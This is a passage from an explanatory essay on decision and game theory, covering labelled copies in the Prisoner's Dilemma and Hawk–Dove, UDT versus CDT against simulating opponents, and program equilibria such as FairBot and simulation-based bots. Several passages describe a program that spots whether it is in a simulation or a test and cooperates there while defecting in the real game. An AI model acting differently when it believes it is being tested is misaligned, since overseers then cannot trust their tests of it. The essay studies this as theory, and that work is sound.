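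The expected payoff is highest at q = 3/4, where it is $212.50. The copies then act differently 37.5% of the time, both cooperate 56.25% of the time and both defect 6.25% of the time. With a colour strategy, they act differently every time.

| Policy both copies follow | Payoff if red | Payoff if blue | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Cooperate with probability 3/4 | $212.50 on average | $212.50 on average | $212.50 |
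| Cooperate if blue, defect if red | $500 | $0 | $250 |
| Cooperate if red, defect if blue | $0 | $500 | $250 |

In any Prisoner's Dilemma, copies that toss coins can do better than copies that always cooperate exactly when T + S exceeds 2R, and the same condition applies to copies that use their colours. Coins work less well than colours because the copies sometimes end up choosing the same action.

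If the copies could exchange messages before acting, they could do almost as well with independent coin tosses as with colours. Each copy could toss ten coins, read the results as a binary number and send it to the other. The copy with the lower number would then cooperate and the other would defect. The chance of the two numbers being equal is 1 in 1,024. Engineers use similar methods to pick a leader among identical computer processes. The copies would in effect be giving themselves labels by comparing their tosses. In a mirror match they can't communicate, so they need a label from someone else.

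The defender's two replies from 2014 now lead to different choices. According to the first, selfish copies act alike, so each can get $200 by cooperating or an expected $212.50 by tossing a coin. The second reply, based on the symmetric prior, was an argument against a colour strategy when it was worth $150. Now that a colour strategy is worth $250, the same reasoning favours using colours. The copies must also break the tie between the two colour strategies in the same way, so they can't treat red and blue alike.

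The choice between the replies depends on whether a copy should keep using its prior after seeing its colour. Suppose the tie-break selects "cooperate if blue, defect if red". The blue copy gets nothing by following it, and knows this as soon as it sees its colour. In the original token trade, a copy could also justify cooperating by expecting its twin to do the same, but the blue copy can't, because its twin will defect. The blue copy is in much the same position as someone who pays Omega, except that the red copy actually exists and gets $500.

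A blue copy that rejects the plan and defects gets $100 instead of nothing, and the red copy also gets $100 instead of $500. Copies that expect to abandon a colour strategy in this way can't rely on getting its $250. Copies that decide after seeing their colours, but treat the colours alike and still regard their choices as linked, do best by tossing the coins. So only copies that will keep to the policy that looks best before they see their colours can get the colour strategy's $37.50 advantage.

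### Hawk–Dove and the owner rule

Labels can help even players who aren't copies and so can't assume that the others will follow whatever policy they pick. In Hawk–Dove, two animals want the same prize. A Hawk fights for it. A Dove shares it with another Dove and gives way to a Hawk. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and an injury is worth −4. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or get injured, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

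| | The other plays Hawk | The other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **This animal plays Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **This animal plays Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population plays Hawk, the expected payoff is −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p for a Hawk and 1 − p for a Dove. These are equal when p is one half, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, of the kind Nash proved must exist. Each animal's expected payoff is then 0.5, and a quarter of all meetings end in a fight.

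Suppose one animal always arrives first, and all the animals follow the rule "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder". The owner gets 2 and the intruder gets 0, so an animal that is equally often owner and intruder averages 1, twice as much as before. It can't gain by breaking the rule. If it always plays Hawk, it gets 2 as owner and −1 as intruder, and if it always plays Dove, it gets 1 and 0, so either way it averages 0.5. The reverse rule, "Dove if owner, Hawk if intruder", is equally good on these payoffs. Ownership therefore works as a label, as long as the owner doesn't fight better or value the prize more.

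A population of Doves also averages 1 without any labels, but it isn't stable. A single Hawk among Doves gets 2 from every meeting, so Hawks will spread. Copies that choose one policy for both players avoid this problem because neither can switch to Hawk while the other still plays Dove. In this game 2R equals T + S, so under a symmetric prior, copies do equally well by always playing Dove or by using a label. Self-interested strangers need the label to reach the same average.

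*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports an experiment in which people played Hawk–Dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time. When the experimenters matched everyone within one population, play came close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. When they split the same players into two populations and matched people across them, without changing the payoffs, play moved clearly towards an asymmetric outcome.

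### Correlated equilibrium

The owner rule is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Suppose a mediator picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own action. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light serves as the mediator when it shows one driver green and the other red.

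In Hawk–Dove, the mediator could toss a fair coin to decide which animal should play Hawk and which should play Dove. The animal told to play Hawk knows that the other will play Dove, so it gets 2 by obeying and 1 by disobeying. The animal told to play Dove knows that the other will play Hawk, so it gets 0 by obeying and −1 by disobeying. Both obey, and each averages 1. The owner rule has the same effect but uses the order of arrival instead of a coin.

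A mediator can't bring about cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original token trade, whatever the other player does, keeping is worth $100 more than giving, so a player told to give gains $100 by disobeying. The same holds for any strictly dominated action, because some other action is better whatever the others do, and no message about their actions can change that. Players never choose a strictly dominated action in a correlated equilibrium, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

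Raising T to $500 doesn't change this. A blue player who knows that the red player will defect gets $100 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Strangers would therefore not keep to "cooperate if blue, defect if red", even though it has the highest expected payoff under a symmetric prior. Copies that follow it do so because one policy governs both of them, and they use the colours only to decide which copy does what.

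Dai's $10 game is different because both players want the same outcomes. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that when all players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium and gives each player the highest possible expected utility. Nobody gains by cheating, so an agent can follow UDT without proving anything about the other players' programs, although the players still need to break ties in the same way. The argument excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players have a reason to cheat.

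### Red and blue players in the laboratory

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, tested whether people would start acting on a colour that meant nothing. They recruited 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, and ran 32 sessions of 16 to 26 players each. In 24 sessions, they randomly gave half the players a red label and half a blue one, and told players the colour of each opponent. In the other eight, nobody had a colour. They chose red and blue because an earlier experiment had found them about equally prominent in people's minds.

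The players met changing, anonymous opponents in 32 rounds of Hawk–Dove. The payoffs were those in the table above, except that two Hawks got −2 each, which corresponds to an injury cost of 6. In the symmetric equilibrium of this version, players choose Hawk a third of the time and expect about 0.67 each. If they follow a colour rule when red meets blue, one colour gets 2 and the other 0, which raises the average to 1.

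Evolutionary game theory gives a reason to expect a rule in which one colour plays Hawk and the other plays Dove when they meet. If blue players happen to play Hawk against red players less than a third of the time, red players do better by playing Hawk against them. As more red players do this, blue players do better by playing Dove against red ones. A small accidental difference therefore grows until one colour always plays Hawk against the other, and either colour can end up in that role. Two players of the same colour can't use this rule, so the theory still predicts the mixed equilibrium for them.

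Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis call this a discriminatory convention, and they report that one evolved when players had colours. Before colours are assigned, each player has an even chance of being on the winning side and can expect 1 from a meeting between colours. But players kept their colours throughout a session, so those with the losing colour get nothing in every meeting that follows the rule, which is less than the 0.67 they could expect if everyone ignored colour. They still have a reason to comply, because a player who answers Hawk with Hawk loses 2.

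The players also played 32 rounds of a game with a third option, a form of cooperation that the experimenters identified only by a number. Two cooperators got 3 each, more than either player gets in any equilibrium of the game. A Hawk got 4 against a cooperator, who lost 1, so cooperating was never a best reply. Two-thirds of the sessions with colour labels and half of the others began with plain Hawk–Dove, and the rest began with the three-option game. The experimenters varied the order to see whether a convention from one game would affect what people thought was fair in the other.

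Players on the losing side of the colour convention cooperated with each other most of the time, while the rest did not. Standard game theory predicts that nobody will cooperate in this game. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis explain the result with a modified version of Matthew Rabin's theory, in which people value returning kindness for kindness as well as money. On their account, an arbitrary label can influence what people feel entitled to, as well as help them choose between equilibria. The experiment doesn't show how copies would behave, because the players didn't run a common program and they learned the convention over many rounds, whereas copies in a mirror match have to settle on a policy before their only move.

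### Why strangers may not share a tie-break

Copies can use any tie-break built into their program, because both have it. McAllister asked what would happen in Dai's game if the players had different programs and Omega labelled them with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2. One reader suggested alphabetical order, which puts clubs first. Another pointed out that card players usually rank spades above clubs. If one player goes by the alphabet and the other by rank, and each gives A to the suit that comes first, they always choose the same letter and get nothing, whereas they would win half the time by tossing coins.

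*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for learning programs that train separately and then have to work together. In one example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. As in the game with four colours, players who can't refer to the levers by shared names do best to choose the one that stands out, even though it is worth less.

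An earlier algorithm called other-play finds the tenth lever by looking for policies that still work when someone rearranges the names. Treutlein and colleagues show that it can fail when several incompatible policies are equally good by its standard. They add a tie-breaking function that all the players share, and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it. But they conclude that they had formalised the wrong problem, because research on coordination between strangers was supposed to avoid such arbitrary agreements. They propose letting players share the general ideas behind an algorithm but not its code, parameters or random seeds, all of which copies share.

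Strangers can create a convention through repeated play. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analyse repeated coordination games between players who have identical preferences but are unsure how their partners will choose among several equilibria. The players can use precedents to achieve and maintain coordination. In a two-action game, for example, they can each toss a coin every round until they coordinate, which takes two rounds on average, and then use that success to guide their later choices.

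Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that a precedent doesn't determine how players should continue it. After their first success, both players could repeat their actions forever, or both could switch actions every round. Either plan keeps them coordinated, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they fail in the next round. Further successes don't solve this problem, because any finite record fits many patterns. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the players already need a convention for extending precedents, so rationality alone can't guarantee that they will learn to coordinate.

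People may also fail to find the best way of learning even when there is only one. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the information players had and how much they needed to work out. Irrelevant information and task complexity could hinder it, so an extra label might make coordination harder for such players. Copies may find the task just as hard, but if one decides to extend a precedent by repeating or by switching, the other will use the same rule.

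## Labels when one program can read or run the other

The 2014 argument about painted copies began with an opponent that runs the player's code, unlike a mirror match, where neither copy reads or runs the other's code. Against that opponent, a label can be worth money because an agent can use it to tell whether it is the player who will collect the winnings or only a copy that the opponent is running.

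### An opponent with a copy inside

The critic wanted a case where CDT does better than UDT although nobody reads the player's mind. For any program X, the critic defined an opponent called BOT^X by the rule

BOT^X(Y) = X(BOT^X).

To choose its move against an opponent Y, BOT^X runs the program X on a Prisoner's Dilemma against BOT^X and copies X's move. This calculation doesn't depend on Y, so BOT^X makes the same move against everyone.

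A UDT agent that plays against BOT^UDT can see that its opponent will run UDT on the same problem. Both will therefore make the same choice, and the agent gets $200 if they cooperate and $100 if they defect. UDT cooperates, so BOT^UDT cooperates with everyone. A CDT agent defects against it and collects $300.

BOT^CDT always defects, because CDT does. Both kinds of agent can do no better than defect in return, for $100.

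| | Against BOT^UDT | Against BOT^CDT |
|---|---|---|
| **UDT agent** | $200 | $100 |
| **CDT agent** | $300 | $100 |

The critic compared CDT and UDT against the same opponent. CDT wins more than UDT against BOT^UDT, and the two win the same amount against BOT^CDT. The critic added that CDT does at least as well as UDT against BOT^X for every X, which is true because defecting is the best reply to any opponent whose move is fixed. The defender instead compared the $200 that UDT wins against BOT^UDT with the $100 that CDT wins against BOT^CDT.

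### Which comparison is fair

The critic argued that the rules name one particular opponent. If UDT's source code, written as a number, is 1893463, then the opponent is BOT^1893463 no matter who plays. In a mirror match, the opponent is instead a copy of whoever is playing. The program inside BOT^1893463 matches the UDT player only by coincidence, so on this account nobody has read the player's code.

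The defender answered that BOT^UDT can be sure of matching a UDT player's move only if it contains a perfect copy of that player, including everything the player currently knows, and found it hard to see how this didn't count as mind reading. Defecting wouldn't help the UDT player, since the copy would defect too. The defender granted that not controlling the computations in one's surroundings is sometimes an advantage, but thought CDT had this advantage only because its code happened to differ from the code inside the opponent.

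They also disagreed about what CDT would have won by cooperating with BOT^CDT. The defender said $200, because the copy of CDT inside the bot would have cooperated too. The critic replied that BOT^CDT always defects, so assuming that CDT cooperates means assuming something false, from which any payoff can be derived. Schwarz later raised the same difficulty about supposing that a function gives an output it doesn't give. The critic avoided this difficulty by comparing two different agents, and never asked what UDT would have won if it had defected.

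Which comparison applies depends on the opponents the agent will face. Someone sending an agent against an existing BOT^UDT should send a CDT agent or a program that always defects, while someone whose agent will meet opponents built from its own code should send UDT. An agent that is already playing can't swap its code for another agent's, so a UDT agent can't get the $300 in the table unless something distinguishes it from the copy inside BOT^UDT.

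In another example from the same discussion, the opponent doesn't contain a copy of the agent. In a population where 99% of agents use UDT and 1% use CDT, agents meet at random without knowing which theory their opponent uses. UDT agents cooperate, since 99% of their opponents will do what they do, and average $198. CDT agents defect and average $298. If everyone can see which theory an opponent uses, UDT agents cooperate only with each other and average $199, while CDT agents get $100. The visible mark reverses the ranking because, like a green beard, it carries information about behaviour.

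### When the copy inside has another colour

The defender answered that UDT could do as well as CDT if the player differed even trivially from the copy inside BOT. Suppose BOT runs a blue copy of the agent and the real player is red. Both can read BOT's code and see that the copy inside is blue. The defender proposed the policy "cooperate if the colour inside BOT is mine". Under this policy the blue copy cooperates, so BOT cooperates, while the red player defects.

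| Policy | Blue copy inside BOT | Red player | Player's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperates | cooperates | $200 |
| Always defect | defects | defects | $100 |
| Cooperate if the colours match | cooperates | defects | $300 |
| Defect if the colours match | defects | cooperates | $0 |

Here the blue copy has no winnings to lose, whereas in a mirror match the red copy's $300 would come at the blue copy's expense. An agent that chooses its policy before learning its colour will want the matching rule, because under that rule the real player gets $300 and nobody else gets anything.

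The particular colours still don't matter. If the player were blue and the copy inside BOT red, the same policy would still win $300. The policy works because an agent can tell whether it is the player or the copy by checking whether its colour matches the one in BOT's code. In a mirror match both copies would see a difference and defect, but against BOT only the player sees one.

The plan needs the blue copy to cooperate even though it will win nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain why a simulated agent might do this. Player 1 can give $10 to player 2, who receives $30 and can then return some of it, say $15. On the standard analysis, player 2 has no reason to return anything, so player 1 gives nothing. But if player 1 may simulate player 2 first, a player 2 who has just received $30 must consider that it may be the simulation. In that case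 it should return a good amount, so that player 1 will give money to the real player 2.

How much weight to put on this depends on how likely player 2 is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. A label could remove the doubt by showing player 2 whether it is in the simulation. Player 2 would then return $15 in the simulation and keep all $30 in the real game, so player 1 would learn nothing useful from simulating it.

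### Newcomb's problem with colours

The defender compared BOT with a painted version of Newcomb's problem, in which Omega predicts the agent's choice by simulating a blue copy of the agent and then lets a red copy choose. Under the policy "take one box if blue, both if red", the blue copy leaves the visible $1,000, so Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The red copy then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Always taking one box yields $1,000,000, always taking both yields $1,000, and "take both if blue, one if red" yields nothing.

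The defender didn't expect Omega to make this mistake, because Omega is trying to predict the player and would avoid adding any information that "gives the game away". By the critic's account, the program inside BOT matches the player only by coincidence, so nobody has taken such care with it. It would be a still greater coincidence if the copy's memories matched the player's in every detail. The defender concluded that the copy would probably differ from the player in some way, and that a UDT agent could use the difference to win as much as a CDT agent.

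### Randomising the colour

The critic accepted the point about colours and changed the opponent. The new one, MBOT^X, runs X′, a version of X with randomised irrelevant experiences:

MBOT^X(Y) = X′(MBOT^X).

Knowing the player's prior over irrelevant experiences, or something close to it, is enough to write MBOT, even without knowing what the player has experienced. The critic remarked that the prior isn't complicated or hard to predict, though the experiences may be.

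No single colour now appears in the opponent's code, so the player can't check whether its own colour matches. It can still choose some labels on which to defect. Suppose there are many equally likely labels, and that MBOT draws the copy's label independently of the player's. If the agent's policy is to defect on a fraction f of the labels, MBOT defects with probability f, and so does the player. In the token trade, a player receives $200 if the opponent cooperates and an extra $100 if it defects itself. Its expected winnings are therefore

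200(1 − f) + 100f = 200 − 100f dollars.

The payoff is highest when f, the share of labels on which the program defects, is zero, so the best policy is to cooperate on every label. Defecting on one label in ten brings $190, and defecting on half of them brings $150.

The result depends on choosing the policy before seeing the label. Suppose there are a million labels and the player has already seen its own. If it defects on that label alone, it gains $100 for certain, and its expected loss from the chance that MBOT drew the same label is only $0.0002. But an agent that reasons this way would defect whichever label it saw, and so would the copy inside MBOT, leaving the player with $100. An agent that decides beforehand also multiplies the $100 gain by the one-in-a-million chance of drawing that label. Its expected gain from defecting on any one label is then $0.0001, which is less than the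 expected loss of $0.0002.

MBOT doesn't need exactly the right prior. Let a be the probability that the player has a certain label and m the probability that MBOT gives that label to the copy. Defecting on the label changes the expected winnings by 100a − 200m dollars, so it pays only if a is more than twice m. In that case, an agent that was equally likely to be the player or the copy would be more than two-thirds sure of being the player after seeing the label. A skewed prior had to pass the same threshold in the mirror match. BOT with a blue copy inside is the extreme case, since the player is certain to be red and the copy is blue.

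A tester faces the same problem as MBOT's designer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if one player sees only how the other's program behaves on certain test inputs, the program can behave differently on all other inputs without anyone noticing. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

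MBOT makes the critic's example work again, because a UDT agent cooperates with MBOT^UDT and gets $200, while a CDT agent defects and gets $300. The argument over labels therefore doesn't resolve the two sides' disagreement about which comparison is fair.

### A copy drawn by chance

In *Lucky Omega Problem*, a later forum post, a Programmer submits a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for her. Omega draws the opponent, X, at random from all programs up to a certain length. Her program receives "yes" if X has exactly the same code and "no" otherwise. X always receives "yes", even if their codes differ. The Programmer collects her program's winnings but not X's.

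The Programmer submits an agent that tries to maximise her winnings, and the agent hears "yes". This label is evidence about the agent's position, because X always hears "yes" and the player almost never does. The agent should therefore think it is probably X. With the token trade's payoffs, cooperating brings the Programmer $200 if the agent is X and costs her $100 if it is the player. An agent that judges only by what its act causes should cooperate if it thinks the chance of being X is above one third.

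A CDT agent therefore cooperates here. It can do so because it allows that it may be the copy, in which case its act causes X's move. The CDT agent in the 2014 exchange, by contrast, assumed that it was the real player. According to the post, an FDT agent also cooperates.

The post's version of UDT defects, because it does what the best program in its place would do. If the Programmer submits the cooperating agent and Omega draws the same program, she gets $200. If she instead submits a program that always defects, Omega is just as likely to draw the cooperating agent, and in that case she gets $300. All the theories in the post imply that she should have submitted the program that always defects, but they differ on what the agent should do once she has submitted it and it has heard "yes".

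One reader thought there was no deeper fact than that, given "yes", the Programmer wants an agent that cooperates, while before any draw she wants one that doesn't. This reader preferred to use the updated probabilities but thought other decision theorists might reasonably differ. Another reader thought the UDT answer was right and not strange. People disagree in the same way about whether a red copy should go on using its prior, but here the copies share an aim, so selfishness can't fully explain the disagreement.

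### Programs that compare text

In a program game, two people each submit a program, each program can read the other's code before choosing, and the people collect the payoffs. One such program, BOT, ignores its opponent's code. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could gain by changing only their own program.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates only with an identical program. J. V. Howard described it in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004. Two people who submit this program get $200 each. If one switches to any other program, the other person's program defects, so the one who switched gets at most $100. Both people submitting it is an equilibrium even under CDT, because each person's choice of program causes the other program's response.

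In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a clique of identical programs. Whether painted CliqueBots cooperate depends on where the organiser records their colours. If the programs have the same text and see their colours through a camera, they cooperate and get $200 each. If one program has a line setting its colour to red and the other has a line setting it to blue, the texts differ, so both defect and get $100 each, even if neither ever uses that line.

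A programmer could give the program a list of acceptable texts that includes both the red and blue versions. Red and blue copies would then cooperate with each other, but neither would cooperate with a green copy. Barasz and colleagues find this unsatisfying because somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list, and the program doesn't do that reasoning itself.

Text comparison can support unequal outcomes, but not "cooperate if blue, defect if red". Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others can't prevent them from getting. In the token trade that amount is $100, which a player can always get by defecting. The colour strategy gives the blue program's owner nothing, so that owner would submit a different program. In a mirror match,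 by contrast, nobody can replace the blue copy's program without also replacing the red copy's.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can ignore an arbitrary label in its opponent's code if it bases its choice on what the opponent will do rather than on how the code looks. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. Arithmetic can express statements about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

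It is harder to see what two FairBots will do, because each one cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 decides between them. Let A be the statement "red cooperates with blue" and B the statement "blue cooperates with red". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Blue cooperates if it can prove that red will, so if A has a proof, B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
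2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of the combined statement "A and B" contains a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. The axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, if they prove that a statement is true provided it has a proof, they also prove the statement itself. So they prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

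Step 4 is the surprising one. Löb showed that a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can prove anyway, even though it seems that a reliable system should be able to do so for any statement.

The argument depends on what the two programs do, so their texts need not be the same. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate, and so will some that reason from different axioms. A line of code that sets the colour makes no difference unless it changes the search or what the program does with the result.

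FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, winning $200 when it could have won $300 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. For this second proof, it may use the extra axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

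FairBot and PrudentBot get different results from BOT. Against BOT^FairBot, FairBot needs a proof that the copy inside will cooperate, which is the same as a proof that FairBot itself will cooperate in this game. Löb's theorem therefore applies again, and FairBot gets $200, like UDT. To cooperate with BOT^PrudentBot, PrudentBot must prove both that BOT^PrudentBot will cooperate with it and that BOT^PrudentBot will defect against a program that always defects. It can't prove both, because BOT^PrudentBot makes the same move against everyone. PrudentBot and the copy inside therefore both defect, and PrudentBot gets $100. Against BOT^UDT, which cooperates with everyone, PrudentBot defects and gets $300. PrudentBot thus gets what CDT would get from both kinds of BOT, although it cooperates in a mirror match.

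FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, which choose based only on what they can prove about how an opponent behaves towards them and towards certain simpler programs. When two modal agents meet, nothing else in their code affects the outcome, so a difference in colour can't stop them cooperating. But they also can't respond to a colour in an opponent's code when doing so would be beneficial, as it was against BOT. An opponent outside the class can still reward or punish any feature. If it cooperates only with red programs, red is no longer an arbitrary label, because being red changes how the opponent acts.

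Actual programs can't search for proofs forever. A version of FairBot that checks all proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough, though the search may take too long to be practical. Duclaux and colleagues call this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They answered a question that earlier work had left open, which was what DupocBot does against CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

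Their solution resembles the proof that colour-symmetric copies act alike, but it exchanges the two actions instead of the two colours. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof in their system gives another of the same length. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and in the token trade it would win $300. The exchange works because these programs never refer to the payoffs, which differ between the two actions.

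A program can have difficulty proving that another program's proof search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than any the failed search covered. In one of their examples, a program cooperates with everyone except an opponent whose text is exactly CupodBot's. It will therefore cooperate with DupocBot, but nobody knows whether DupocBot can prove this within its limit. If DupocBot can't, it will defect even though the other program cooperates. A check on the opponent's text can therefore prevent mutual cooperation even if the opponent passes it.

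### Cooperation by simulation

Running a program is often easier than proving something about it, but if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

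Suppose red and blue copies of this program meet and ε is 1%. Red usually runs blue, which usually runs red, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain is certain to end and contains 100 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one after it, so the first cooperates too. The colours have no effect because each program responds only to the other's output. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

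Somebody who submits a different program can't gain from it. Suppose the new program cooperates with probability q, whether the opponent is simulating it or playing against it. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the new program expects

200[ε + (1 − ε)q] + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 200ε + (100 − 200ε)q dollars.

If ε is below one half, the program's average payoff rises with q and reaches $200 when the program always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, the FairBot earns slightly less than its opponent. With ε at 1%, the FairBot gets $99 on average and the defector gets $102.

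This calculation assumes that a program behaves the same way when an opponent simulates it. If some label showed a program that it was in a simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in the real game, earning $300. This policy exploits BOT when the simulated copy has another colour. A simulating program therefore has to hide whether the game is simulated or real, as MBOT does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, design their programs so that the programs they simulate can't tell they are in a simulation.

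The original program may never finish with three players, because each run starts up to two more, or 2 − 2ε on average. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, and simulates everyone in those rounds. The number of rounds shrinks with each level of simulation, so the process ends.

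With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any payoffs that are possible in the game and give every player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In the version of the token trade where T is $500, the shared numbers can serve as a coin flip that decides which program defects and which cooperates. Each owner then expects $250, as copies did with a colour strategy and a symmetric prior, but nobody has to assign colours. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that text comparison can.

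*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a simulation-based program, the ε-grounded FairBot, and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. Two owners who prefer different methods can therefore cooperate even though their programs have almost no text in common.

Both methods are hard to use on programs that other people have written. Cooper and colleagues doubt that one could prove much about the output of a large neural network, and simulations can take a long time. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source, analysing code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). A later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces code with strategies in ordinary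 prose, which a language model reads and carries out. Small differences in wording then needn't matter, but the outcome still depends on how the model interprets the text.

### Cooperation by similarity

Agents may be able to cooperate even if they can't read or run each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies players whose programs receive only a number that measures how different the programs are. Each program cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold.

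In the main example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, the gap is ¼. The first program then cooperates if its noise is at most ¼, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second if its noise is at most ½, which happens half the time. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both programs always cooperate.

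A player who lowers the threshold from 1 to 1 − x, to defect more often, also makes the programs less alike. Their program then defects with probability 2x, because its threshold falls by x and the gap rises by x. The other program defects with probability x. In the token trade, the change brings the player 100 × 2x dollars and costs them the same amount, 200x dollars. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but only just. If cooperating were worth more than $200 to the other player, lowering the threshold would lose money.

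Paint affects these programs only if the measure of difference includes it. Suppose different colours add an amount c, below 1, to the number that both programs receive. With thresholds of 1, each program then cooperates with probability 1 − c, and its expected payoff is 200 − 100c dollars. Owners who know about the extra amount can raise both thresholds by c. Leaving paint out of the measure is better, because Oesterheld and colleagues intend the number to reflect how similarly the two programs make the decision at hand.

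A badly chosen measure could favour one player. With some measures, the token trade has an equilibrium in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates two-thirds of the time, so that their owners get about $133 and $233 respectively. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same amount if no outcome would raise one player's payoff without lowering the other's. The game must be symmetric, and each player's action must add a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest for copies, and give little information when the programs are very different. The token trade meets the conditions on the game, but not when T is $500, where a colour strategy is profitable.

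This kind of cooperation is hard to learn. When Oesterheld and colleagues randomly initialised two programs and let them take turns learning the best reply to each other, the programs generally ended up defecting. Programs first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues consider partial information more generally, and one of their theorems shows why colour is a poor basis for cooperation between strangers. Suppose each player can replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. The equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs then have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game without programs. If a program can see only its opponent's colour, a player can submit a defecting program of the same colour. The opponent can't respond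 to the switch, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. In a library of eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation generally increased as the programs could learn more about which opponent they faced, except in some narrow cases where they could learn very little.
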